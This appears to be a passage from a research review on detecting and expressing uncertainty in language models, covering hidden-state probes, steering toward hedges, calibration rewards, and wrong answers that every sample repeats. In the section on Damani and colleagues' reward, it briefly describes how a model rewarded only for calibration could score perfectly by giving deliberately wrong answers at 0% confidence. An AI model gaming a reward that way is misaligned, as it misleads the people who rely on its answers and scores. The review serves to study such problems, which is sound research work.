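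Ji and colleagues then strengthened the hedging direction in answers they had flagged as likely errors, by an amount that depended on the gap between the semantic entropy and the uncertainty expressed in the wording. Confident wrong answers fell by about 30% on average. For Llama 3.1 8B, they fell from 32.4% of answers to 22.3%, but about two thirds of that drop came from the model giving fewer wrong answers overall, as refusals rose from 19.1% to 27.9%. Only 3.4% of answers were wrong but hedged. The share of correct answers fell by about 2 points.

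Adding a random direction instead of the hedging direction also reduced confident errors. On TriviaQA, the random direction lowered them from 23.3% to 20.1%, nearly as much as the hedging direction, which lowered them to 19.0%. On Natural Questions, the hedging direction lowered them from 40.2% to 26.2%, much more than the random direction, which lowered them to 35.2%.

### Unanimous and divided answers about company accounts

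Probes would be most useful where repeated sampling reveals no doubt. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, July 2026) tested this on FinQA, a set of questions that require calculations from company filings. Three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters each answered about 6,100 questions, writing out their working. Wang called a greedy answer confident if eight resampled answers all agreed with it. Between 15% and 23% of the confident answers were wrong.

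The table shows AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones. The output scores are token probabilities and P(True). One probe uses the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model starts responding, and the other uses the average of the hidden states over the whole response.

| Model and answers | Best output score | Probe before the response | Probe on the response |
|---|---|---|---|
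| Qwen3 8B, unanimous | 0.615 | 0.727 | 0.766 |
| Qwen3 8B, divided | 0.669 | 0.620 | 0.722 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, unanimous | 0.550 | 0.699 | 0.701 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, divided | 0.680 | 0.640 | 0.730 |
| Gemma 2 9B, unanimous | 0.624 | 0.715 | 0.755 |
| Gemma 2 9B, divided | 0.651 | 0.626 | 0.715 |

The probe on the response beat the best output score by 0.13 to 0.15 when the samples were unanimous, but by only 0.05 to 0.06 when they were divided. Wang also fitted a classifier to the output scores using the same labels, and it reached only 0.54 to 0.65 on unanimous answers, so the probe's training doesn't explain its lead there.

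A suitable baseline for the probes is higher than 0.5, because the same kind of probe reached about 0.63 on an untrained version of Qwen3 with random weights. Even a random network's hidden states reflect the words in its input, and some kinds of question are harder than others, so a probe can score above 0.5 by recognizing the kind of question.

The label "unanimous" is also imprecise, because a model whose eight samples all match could still give other answers up to 31% of the time, at 95% confidence. The sampling settings (temperature 0.7, with unlikely tokens excluded) made disagreement rarer than it would be at temperature 1.

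The probe could still help a firm decide which answers to check. If reviewers checked the 20% of Qwen3's answers that the probe rated most suspicious, they would find 45% of all the model's errors. They would find 37% if they chose the same number of answers by P(True), and 20% if they chose at random.

### Doubt, difficulty or recall

A probe may detect that a question is hard without detecting anything about the answer. Wang's results on unanimous answers support this interpretation, since most of the probe's advantage was present before the model began its working, and reading the response as well added at most 0.04. A score that reflects only difficulty can still have a high AUROC, as in Xia and colleagues' simulation.

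The experiments that rank several answers to one question are better evidence against the objection that a probe measures only the question's difficulty. BMW and Volvo Buses are answers to the same question, so a probe that measured only difficulty would give them the same score.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something it has learned, which can happen even when the answer is false. For example, Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in training text, so a model may say he was born there instead of in Honolulu.

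To find errors caused by an association with the subject's name, researchers blocked the flow of information from the name to the rest of the computation. They attributed an error to such an association if the blocking changed the model's predictions more than it did for the average correct answer. For Llama 3 8B, their best probe separated these errors from correct answers with an AUROC of only 0.69, compared with 0.93 for other errors. The probability of the answer token had an AUROC of 0.49 for these errors, no better than guessing, compared with 0.86 for other errors.

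Some of this difference is expected, because the sorting method selects errors that depend on the subject's name as strongly as correct answers do. But the finding fits Anthropic's account, in which a familiar name can suppress a refusal even if the model doesn't know the fact. The finding matters most for popular subjects. Association errors made up 14% of answers about the subjects with the most Wikipedia views and 1% of answers about those with the fewest, while other errors made up 34% and 94%, respectively.

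The problem may be smaller for calculations. Wang's probe had its largest advantage on answers where the model had found the right figures but combined them wrongly or got the sign wrong. A false association with a name is unlikely to cause such errors.

### Moving a probe to new questions

Probes trained to predict whether an answer is correct transfer poorly between tasks. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others, where they rarely did better than the model's output probabilities. Most exceptions were between tasks that needed similar skills, such as two kinds of factual recall.

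Wang found in 2026 that probes can transfer poorly even between similar subjects. Moving a probe between FinQA and TAT-QA, two sets of questions about company reports, lowered its AUROC by 0.07 to 0.16. On the new set, the transferred probe usually did worse than the output scores, which need no training. A firm would therefore have to collect marked answers for each new task. Probes that predict semantic entropy may transfer better, as they did for Kossen and colleagues, but Wang did not test them.

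### Information that is present but unused

A successful probe shows that someone can extract information from a model's hidden state, not that the model uses it. Gekhman and colleagues' results suggest that a model may not. Their probe ranked Volvo Buses first, but Gemma never gave that answer in 1,000 attempts.

The interventions by Anthropic and by Ji and colleagues are stronger evidence that models use particular internal signals, because changing the hidden states changed whether a model declined or hedged. They don't show that those signals track the truth, and the signal can be wrong when a name is familiar. Developers may still be able to get more of the useful information into the text. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found that training a model to state its confidence sharpened a pattern already present in its hidden states.

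## Training a model to put its uncertainty into one answer

Probes help only people who can read a model's hidden states. Everyone else depends on what the model writes, so developers have tried to train models to put their uncertainty into the answer itself. Ordinary training does little to encourage this.

### Why most tests reward guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If 1961 has a 55% chance of being right, giving that answer scores 0.55 points on average, while declining to answer scores zero. Answering would score higher on average than declining even if the chance were only 1%.

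*Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that this is why confident errors survive post-training. Developers tune their models to score well on tests of this kind, and guessing raises the score. In one example, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of one of the paper's authors, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the birthday is in autumn.

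Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined give no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but "I don't know" may still score lower on it than a fair answer containing invented facts.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the best policy. Suppose a wrong answer costs k points and the model's chance of being right is p. Answering earns p − k(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the penalty must therefore be

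k = t/(1 − t).

This gives a penalty of 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. At the 75% threshold, answering "1961" would earn an average of 0.55 − 3 × 0.45 = −0.80, so the model should decline to answer. The paper proposes stating the threshold in the instructions of existing benchmarks, because a model can't adjust its caution to a penalty it isn't given.

The argument explains guessing better than it explains the lack of hedges. A grader that checks only the year would give "probably 1961" the same mark as "1961", so it neither rewards nor punishes the hedge. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the argument about grading and adds another source of pressure, human raters, who often prefer confident, fluent answers. A reward model learns to predict their ratings and passes that preference on to the language model during training.

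### Stating the penalty is not enough

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether models respond to a stated penalty for wrong answers. Models including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash could answer each question or decline, with a penalty of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. At 100 points, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models answered almost every question at every penalty, and their stated confidence hardly changed. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

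A simple program can make the decision instead, by withholding any answer whose stated confidence is below the threshold. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 points or more, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. But all ten models still scored below the zero they would have got by declining every question, because their stated confidence was too high.

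These results suggest that new instructions alone would not make existing models more cautious, so the proposal would have to work by giving developers a reason to train for the new scores. The results don't refute the argument about grading, because the researchers tested the models without training them on penalised questions.

### A reward for an honest percentage

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the training reward itself. Their model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a stated confidence q. The reward is

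c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals its chance of being right, p. A model with a 0.6 chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if it states 60% and 0.20 if it states 100%. The highest possible average reward is p², so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

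The first term, c, keeps a model from scoring well by giving wrong answers on purpose. A model rewarded only for calibration could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. With the combined reward, doing this earns 0, less than the 0.36 available for an honest attempt.

If a logarithmic penalty replaces the squared gap, the deliberately wrong answer scores better. It scores 0, while an honest 60% scores an average of 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07. Damani and colleagues prove that their result extends to scoring rules with a bounded penalty, which excludes the logarithmic penalty because it has no upper limit.

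Training with Damani and colleagues' reward also amounts to testing the model at every threshold of the penalty for guessing at once. That penalty scheme can be rescaled so that a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t, which leaves the threshold at t. A model with confidence q should answer whenever t is below q. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, a right answer then earns q − q²/2 and a wrong one loses q²/2. Doubling these amounts gives exactly Damani and colleagues' reward.

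They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. The table compares the results on HotpotQA and six other datasets.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
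| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, plus a second model to judge answers | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Combined reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The combined reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point and nearly eliminated the calibration error there. On the other datasets, calibration was much better than with the ordinary reward but still poor. Most of the benefit came from the reward, not the written analysis. Without the analysis, the calibration error of the model trained with the combined reward rose only to 0.09 on HotpotQA, whereas adding an analysis to the model trained on correctness alone reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

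The loss of accuracy can be larger. In a separate run on maths problems, Damani and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 500 worked examples of how to analyse uncertainty. This version had the best calibration but answered 43.8% of non-maths questions correctly, compared with 52.5% for the model trained on correctness alone. They suggest that the fine-tuning caused the model to lose some of what it had learned.

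When a model gives conflicting answers to the same question in different runs, its confidence in those answers should total at most 100%. On HotpotQA, the trained model's total was about 100%. On less familiar questions, it was often higher, though closer to 100% than when the model was trained with the ordinary reward.

Guo and colleagues trained on factual questions with the same reward, written in a different algebraic form. Calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of errors they class as strongly overconfident, with a stated confidence above 0.7, fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

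### Confidence before and after reasoning

A model can estimate its chance of solving a problem before it starts, then revise the estimate once it has an answer. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models to state both estimates in one response.

During training, the model attempts each question several times. One reward compares the confidence it states before reasoning with the share of those attempts that succeeded. Another compares the confidence it states after reasoning with whether that particular answer was right. For example, if the correct year is 1961 and 55% of attempts give it, the target before reasoning is 0.55. The target after reasoning is 1 for an attempt that answers 1961 and 0 for one that answers 1962.

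Finlay and colleagues argue that each figure needs its own target. This matters more for the second figure. Individual successes and failures average out to the success rate, so training the first figure on them should produce the same estimate with more noise. But training the second figure on the success rate would give the runs that answered 1961 and those that answered 1962 the same target, 0.55, which would teach the model to ignore which answer it reached.

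The researchers trained a 7B and a 30B model on maths problems with numerical answers. The table compares their method with three simpler ones on 1,000 similar problems.

| Confidence training | 7B calibration error | 7B AUROC | 7B accuracy | 30B calibration error | 30B AUROC | 30B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, correctness reward only | 0.211 | 0.502 | 78.9% | 0.162 | 0.528 | 83.3% |
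| After the answer only | 0.092 | 0.753 | 78.6% | 0.029 | 0.807 | 82.6% |
| Before reasoning only | 0.070 | 0.681 | 80.1% | 0.023 | 0.508 | 82.8% |
| Both (CALIBER) | 0.028 | 0.806 | 78.0% | 0.022 | 0.797 | 81.7% |

Training the models to state both figures lowered accuracy by 0.9 points in the smaller model and 1.6 in the larger one, compared with training on the correctness reward alone. The 30B model that stated its confidence only before reasoning had almost the lowest calibration error in the table, but its AUROC was close to chance, so it had probably learned to state nearly the same confidence for every problem.

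These results make all the methods look better than they are, because the researchers used the same 1,000 problems to choose the best version of each model during training. The tests on other subjects don't have this problem. On GPQA, the 30B model's calibration error was 0.025, compared with 0.130 when it stated its confidence only after answering. Swapping the two targets raised the error to 0.143. On SimpleQA, where both models got only about 5% of the questions right, the errors were still high, at 0.296 for the 7B model and 0.399 for the 30B model.

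Reasoning changed the stated confidence only slightly on average. On the unfamiliar subjects, the 7B model's confidence after reasoning was 5.0 points higher than before when the answer was right and 3.6 points lower when it was wrong. These changes were in the right direction but too small to turn high confidence into low confidence.

### A warning during the reasoning

A confidence percentage at the end of an answer comes too late to stop a model from relying on a doubtful step. Guo and colleagues therefore also trained a model to insert an uncertainty marker while it reasons, so that a program could look up the missing fact before the model answers.

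The reward was 5 for a right answer without the marker, 3.5 for a right answer with it, 0 for a wrong answer with it and −2 for a wrong answer without it. If a model has probability p of being right, its average reward is 7p − 2 without the marker and 3.5p with it. Leaving the marker out is better only when p is above 57%, so the answer 1961, at 55%, should include it by a small margin.

Across six factual datasets, training raised accuracy from 17.7% to 28.5%, but this probably overstates how much the model's answers improved. The share of responses that ended with an answer in the required form also rose, from 58.9% to 99.9%. If responses without such an answer were scored as wrong, accuracy among the rest was about 30% before training and 29% after.

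The share of wrong answers that came with a warning rose from 38% to 59%. About four in ten errors therefore still carried none.

### Hedges that match the samples

The methods so far need correct answers for training. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) needs only a set of questions, because it trains a model to choose wording that matches how much its own sampled answers vary.

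They drew ten answers to each of 5,654 PopQA questions and estimated the model's confidence in each answer from how many of the others contradicted it. A second model then added a phrase to each answer to match that confidence, such as "certain" for confidence above 0.9, "likely" for 0.55 to 0.70, "possible" for 0.40 to 0.55 and "unlikely" for 0.2 to 0.3. They fine-tuned the original model on the rewritten answers. Because they kept all ten answers to each question, not just the most common one, the training should change the wording without changing how often the model gives each answer.

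The table shows faithfulness on PopQA, using the score that averages over confidence bins.

| Model | Plain prompt | Prompt asking for hedges | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

For the 13B model, the gains carried over to Natural Questions (0.76) and TriviaQA (0.77), and accuracy on the three datasets fell by 0.5 to 3.6 points. These scores need the same caution as those for prompting, because a model that sounded 50% certain of every answer would score 0.75. The trained model's wording does at least vary, from "very likely" for one film director to "unlikely" for another.

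The second example shows a practical problem with this training, which is that a user who asks a question can get only an improbable answer. Asked who directed *Two of Us*, the model replied that it was "unlikely" to be Bryan Elsley. In the birth-year example, a model trained this way would answer "It is unlikely that he was born in 1962" in 30% of its runs. That answer is faithful to the samples, but it doesn't mention 1961.

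### Learning agreement from pairs of answers

A model can also learn to predict how much its samples would agree, so that a user gets a numerical estimate from one response. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration* (2025) builds its training targets by sampling many responses to each question and grouping them by answer. This moves the repeated sampling from the user to the developer, who must do it before training the model.

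Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) found that two responses per question can be enough to calibrate a model's confidence (*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, first released as *Unsupervised Confidence Calibration for Reasoning LLMs from a Single Generation*). If a model's first answer is 1961, a second answer will match it 55% of the time. One match or mismatch gives very little information about that question, but the average over many similar questions gives more.

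Suppose a model's answers to 100 questions each have an average token probability of about 0.9, and a second answer matches the first on 60 of them. A new answer with a token probability of 0.9 should then get a confidence of 0.6. The method fits a curve that maps each token probability to a confidence and never falls as the probability rises. A second version first trains a small predictor on the model's hidden states, then adjusts the predictor's scores in the same way.

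They tested nine reasoning models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on up to five sets of maths and factual questions. Each calibration set had 400 questions. The table gives averages over 36 combinations of model and dataset.

| Source of confidence | Responses per new question | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 1 | 0.197 | 0.655 |
| Token probabilities adjusted to agreement | 1 | 0.069 | 0.647 |
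| Predictor trained on agreement | 1 | 0.084 | 0.708 |
| Predictor trained on correct answers | 1 | 0.051 | 0.732 |
| Agreement among samples | 100 | 0.090 | 0.836 |

The one-response methods had about the same calibration error as drawing 100 samples, but they were much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. They taught the model how confident to be on average about answers of a certain kind, while repeated sampling measures the model's behaviour on each question.

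Zollo and colleagues also trained a predictor without access to the reasoning model's hidden states, using a different model, Gemma 3 4B, to read the question and response. Its AUROC was 0.705, almost the same as with the reasoning model's own states, so most of what the predictor learned was available to an outside reader of the text. This is useful for customers of commercial models, but it weakens any claim that the method detects uncertainty that isn't visible in the text.

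The method guarantees only that, as the developer adds calibration questions, the stated confidence approaches the average rate at which a second answer would match the first. Adding questions does not shrink the gap between this agreement rate and accuracy. Zollo and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor may inherit errors a model makes consistently.

### What the training teaches

A model trained using correct answers might learn to recognise its errors, or it might learn only to recognise when its answers would vary. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) tested this in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* by training ten small open-weight models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics did not appear in the training data.

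The researchers defined accuracy on a question as the probability the model gives to the right option. They defined consistency as how strongly its probabilities concentrate on any one option,

1 − H/ln M,

where H is the entropy of the probabilities and M is the number of options. If a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others, its consistency is 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is right, but only 0.01 if another one is.

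Before training, the percentages the models stated had an average correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, the correlation was 0.73, but this figure came from a linear probe added to the network instead of written percentages, so part of the rise may be due to that change.

On medical questions, the confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, had a correlation of 0.94 with its consistency and 0.81 with its accuracy. It greatly overestimated its chance of being right on many questions where it reliably chose a wrong option. On arithmetic, where the test problems closely resembled the training ones, the correlation was 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. When the models trained on arithmetic answered science or medical questions, their confidence followed consistency more closely than accuracy. Across all the tests, this tendency was stronger for questions further from the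 training data.

Yax and colleagues attribute the pattern to the information available inside the network. The network computes some spread of answers for every question, so a rule based on that spread works on any subject. Nothing inside the network marks an answer as true, and a model may be as confident in a false answer as in a true one. It can learn from training where it tends to fail on familiar topics, but this doesn't carry over to new ones. The study covers only small models answering without written reasoning, and larger reasoning models may learn more general signs of error.

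A model can be well calibrated and still fail to flag its errors. Suppose a model answers each of 1,000 questions the same way every time it is sampled, and is right on 800 of them. If it can't distinguish the 200 wrong answers from the right ones, Damani and colleagues' reward is highest when it states 80% confidence on all 1,000. It would then be perfectly calibrated, but its wrong answers would have the same stated confidence as its right ones.

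Training on correct answers penalises confidence in errors that a model's samples share, and on familiar topics the model may learn to spot some of them. Training on agreement instead encourages confidence in these errors. In Eikema and colleagues' data, a wrong answer is labelled "certain" when all ten samples share it.

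## Wrong answers that every sample repeats

Majority voting and semantic entropy both treat agreement between samples as evidence that an answer is right, so neither can detect a mistake that a model makes every time.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call a wrong answer that every sample repeats a *self-consistent error*. They take a wrong greedy answer and draw 15 more answers at temperature 0.5. The error is self-consistent if all 15 mean the same as the greedy answer, and inconsistent otherwise.

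Whether a wrong answer counts as one that every sample repeats depends on the sampling temperature. Suppose a wrong single-token answer has probability 0.8 at temperature 1, and the only other possible answer has probability 0.2. At temperature 0.5, the wrong answer's probability rises to 0.94, and the chance that 15 samples all give it is 40%. At temperature 1, that chance is 4%.

### How well existing methods detect them

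Tan and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on trivia and school science questions. For each model and subject, they built two test sets with equal numbers of wrong answers. The errors were all inconsistent in one set and all self-consistent in the other. The table shows the range of AUROC across the eight combinations of model and subject.

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
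|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe trained on the other subject | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe trained on the same subject | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy did worse than chance in six of the eight combinations, which follows almost directly from its definition. If the samples behind every wrong answer agree, those answers all have zero entropy. Suppose 80% of the right answers also have zero entropy, and the samples behind the other 20% vary a little. A right answer then ties with a wrong one 80% of the time and looks less certain the other 20%, which gives an AUROC of 0.4.

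The results for the other methods are more informative because those methods don't compare samples. Token probabilities did badly, probably because an answer the model always repeats tends to have a high probability whether or not it is right. The probes also lost accuracy but stayed well above chance, as Wang's probes did on unanimous answers about company accounts. Adding a probe on a second model that read the same answer improved detection.

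### Errors that remain as models improve

Tan and colleagues also counted both kinds of error in Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their mistakes.

Faulty answer keys could explain part of this, because better models give the true answer more consistently, and a faulty key marks it wrong each time. Such keys also made models look worse on Humanity's Last Exam. Tan and colleagues checked their automatic grader against a human, who disagreed with it on 1 answer in 300, but that check does not show whether the keys are correct. They suggest that common misconceptions in the training data or biases from supervised training may be responsible, but leave the question open.

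Newer models also make many consistent errors. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 200 questions from each of four financial datasets. The study compared the answer to each question with the answers to three altered versions, rather than repeating the same prompt. It did this for up to ten kinds of alteration, including paraphrase, translation and reordering the options.

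Of 2,014 wrong answers, 1,213 (60%) scored at least 0.8 on a consistency scale from 0 to 1. In 78% of those cases, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version of the question. On FinQA, where answers are numbers and mistakes could vary widely, 83% of the errors were highly consistent.

Most errors are consistent partly because most answers are. About 90% of all the answers in the study scored at least 0.8 for consistency, so that group would contain most of the errors even if consistency were a fairly good sign of correctness.

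### GPT-4.1 on hard exam questions

Agreement between samples is much less reassuring on questions that a model often gets wrong. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Kaihua Ding analysed 265,000 samples from three sizes of GPT-4.1. The samples were drawn by 53 participants in a graduate course, who each drew 50 per question at temperature 1. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and AIME, a maths competition whose answers are whole numbers up to 999.

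In the GPQA results, an entry is one participant's 50 samples for one question. At least 80% of the samples gave the same answer in 77% of the full GPT-4.1's entries. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of these high-agreement entries, only four points below the 52% error rate across all entries. GPT-4.1 mini reached 80% agreement in only 62% of entries, and its majority answer was wrong in 36% of those.

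Many of the errors recurred across the different prompts that participants wrote. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for everyone who asked, though usually only two or three people asked each question. Confidently wrong means that at least 80% of its samples agreed and at most 30% were right.

Ding found a similar pattern in a small test of newer Claude models, with ten samples for each of 48 GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its samples on 88% of the questions, and that answer was wrong on 36% of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less consistent, but it was wrong on only 20% of the questions where it reached the same level of agreement.

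Some of the agreement between samples on multiple-choice questions may come from an option's position rather than its content. A model that chooses B whenever it is unsure will give the same answer in every sample on those questions, as long as the options stay in the same order. Ding tested this by asking 48 questions with the options in their original order and in two shuffled orders, with 50 samples each time.

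| | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original order | 50% | 46% |
| Accuracy, shuffled | 29% | 39% |
| Questions with the same majority answer in every order | 35% | 56% |

The fall in accuracy is uncertain because there are so few questions, and for GPT-4.1 mini the 95% intervals overlap (35% to 65% before shuffling, 19% to 41% after). The changes in the majority answer are stronger evidence, since a majority of 50 samples seldom changes by chance unless two options are nearly tied. Testoni and Calixto shuffled the options before every draw, so that a preference for one position shows up as disagreement among the samples.

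The main data have other weaknesses. Nobody recorded which version of each model the participants used, the participants may have shared code, some of the GPQA answer keys appear to be wrong, and the data include no reasoning models. When Ding repeated part of the study with known versions, GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with one another more than GPT-4.1 mini's did (89% against 82% on average), although both models got 48% of the questions right.

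### Reasoning makes wrong answers match

Althoubi measured the effect of reasoning by comparing models with themselves. Qwen3 can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning, using the same weights. For a problem with n wrong samples, of which nₐ give the wrong answer a, the *collision index* is

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

This index is the chance that two wrong samples, picked at random, give the same answer. If five wrong samples split 4 and 1, the index is (4 × 3 + 1 × 0)/(5 × 4) = 0.6. If they split 2, 1, 1 and 1, it is 0.1.

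Whether the wrong samples agree with each other can decide a vote. Suppose a model answers a problem eight times and gets it right three times. If four of the five wrong samples give the same answer, that answer wins by four votes to three, but if only two of them match and the other three all differ, the right answer wins by three votes to two.

Althoubi drew eight samples per problem at temperature 0.6 from the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3. The table shows the average collision index and the share of problems the model got right in fewer than half its samples. Each cell lists the figure without reasoning, then the figure with reasoning.

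| Problems | Collision, 8B | Collision, 32B | Mostly wrong, 8B | Mostly wrong, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 → 0.51 | 0.30 → 0.49 | 11% → 3% | 12% → 3% |
| AIME | 0.14 → 0.26 | 0.10 → 0.19 | 80% → 17% | 79% → 14% |
| AMC | 0.22 → 0.25 | 0.16 → 0.59 | 31% → 6% | 31% → 5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.61 → 0.74 | 47% → 34% | 39% → 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 → 0.75 | 0.59 → 0.77 | 21% → 15% | 19% → 11% |

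Collision rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons. The index covers only problems with at least two wrong samples, and a model makes fewer mistakes when it reasons, so the averages with and without reasoning come from different sets of problems. On MATH-500, the 8B model's average covers 117 problems without reasoning and 25 with it. When Althoubi kept only problems with at least two wrong samples in both modes, collision still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems.

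If reasoning had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the probability of ten rises in a row would be about one in a thousand. Althoubi acknowledges that the comparisons aren't fully independent, because they involve only two sets of weights. Faulty answer keys could also contribute to the rises. If the key is wrong, a model that solves a problem correctly in every run will have a collision index of 1, and reasoning makes such runs more common.

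### Why voting still works about as well

Reasoning also makes the model right more often, so matching errors could change the vote on fewer problems. Averaged over the ten comparisons, the share of problems on which most samples were wrong fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. Some of these problems had no right samples, so no vote could have solved them.

The two effects roughly cancelled. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples instead of taking one raised accuracy by 1.1 points for the four reasoning models in the study and by 3.5 points for the other four. But the reasoning models had fewer errors to correct, and voting removed about a quarter of the errors in both groups. On the other four datasets combined, it removed 16% of the reasoning models' errors and 9% of the other models' errors.

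Voting may work less well for reasoning models on problems where at least one sample was right but fewer than half were. It found the right answer to 9.8% of these problems for the reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. The difference could easily be due to chance, because the reasoning models had few such problems.

Agreement still predicted correctness well. For the two Qwen3 models, its AUROC was 0.92 to 0.96 on MATH-500 and 0.81 to 0.89 on the other datasets combined. In every comparison, the AUROC was slightly lower with reasoning on.

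Lucky guesses put an upper limit on these scores for multiple-choice questions. Althoubi supposes that a model knows a fraction K of the answers and guesses the rest evenly, with a chance c of guessing right. If its accuracy is a, then

K = (a − c)/(1 − c),

and the highest possible AUROC is

K/a + ½(1 − K)c/a.

The first term is the share of right answers that the model reached without guessing. The second is half the share that it guessed, because no signal from the model can separate a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Gemma 3 12B got 38.6% of the GPQA questions right, so it answered about 18% of them without guessing, and more than half of its right answers were lucky guesses. This limited the AUROC to 0.735, so the 0.605 that its agreement achieved is less poor than it looks.

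### Giving confident samples more votes

If wrong samples were less confident than right ones, weighting each vote by confidence might correct a wrong majority. Althoubi tested seven weighting methods on eight models and five datasets. The weights came from signals such as token probabilities and response length, and one method combined six signals. After correction for the number of tests, none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than plain voting. Even before correction, only five passed the usual 5% threshold, fewer than the 14 or so expected by chance.

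Weighted and plain voting chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, and where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. Suppose five samples give 1961 and three give 1962. For 1962 to win the weighted vote, its samples need an average weight more than 5/3 times that of the others, which is impossible if all the weights lie between 0.9 and 1.

Other researchers have had more success with weighted voting. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova cite a method called CISC, which weights samples by the model's self-assessed confidence and matches or beats plain voting with fewer samples. Althoubi compared the methods at a fixed eight samples and did not measure how many each needed, so the two results are compatible.

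The best weighting formula may also change when reasoning is turned on or off. In the combined method, the best weight for the answer's token probability was positive for Qwen3-8B without reasoning and negative with it. A high probability after a long chain of reasoning may show only that the reasoning had already reached an answer. But this weight also depends on the other five signals, so the change of sign doesn't prove that token probability would be misleading on its own.

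### Stable false answers after post-training

Post-training can also make false answers more stable by concentrating a model's probability on fewer answers. *The Alignment Paradox* examined wrong trivia answers to which post-trained models had assigned an average token probability of at least 0.95. When the researchers drew ten more samples, many of the errors persisted, especially at low temperatures.

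| Model | Temperature | Errors that persisted | Right answer appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.7 | 68.4% | 7.1% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1.0 | 44.1% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7 | 72.3% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0 | 49.5% | 10.8% |

Raising the temperature therefore exposed more of the errors as unstable but seldom produced the right answer.

The paper reports that semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for post-trained ones. The 0.51 figure is unlikely to hold for post-trained models in general, since agreement between samples did much better in Althoubi's experiments on such models. The figure is close to the paper's results for confident answers alone, and selecting only confident answers removes most of the cases where samples would disagree.

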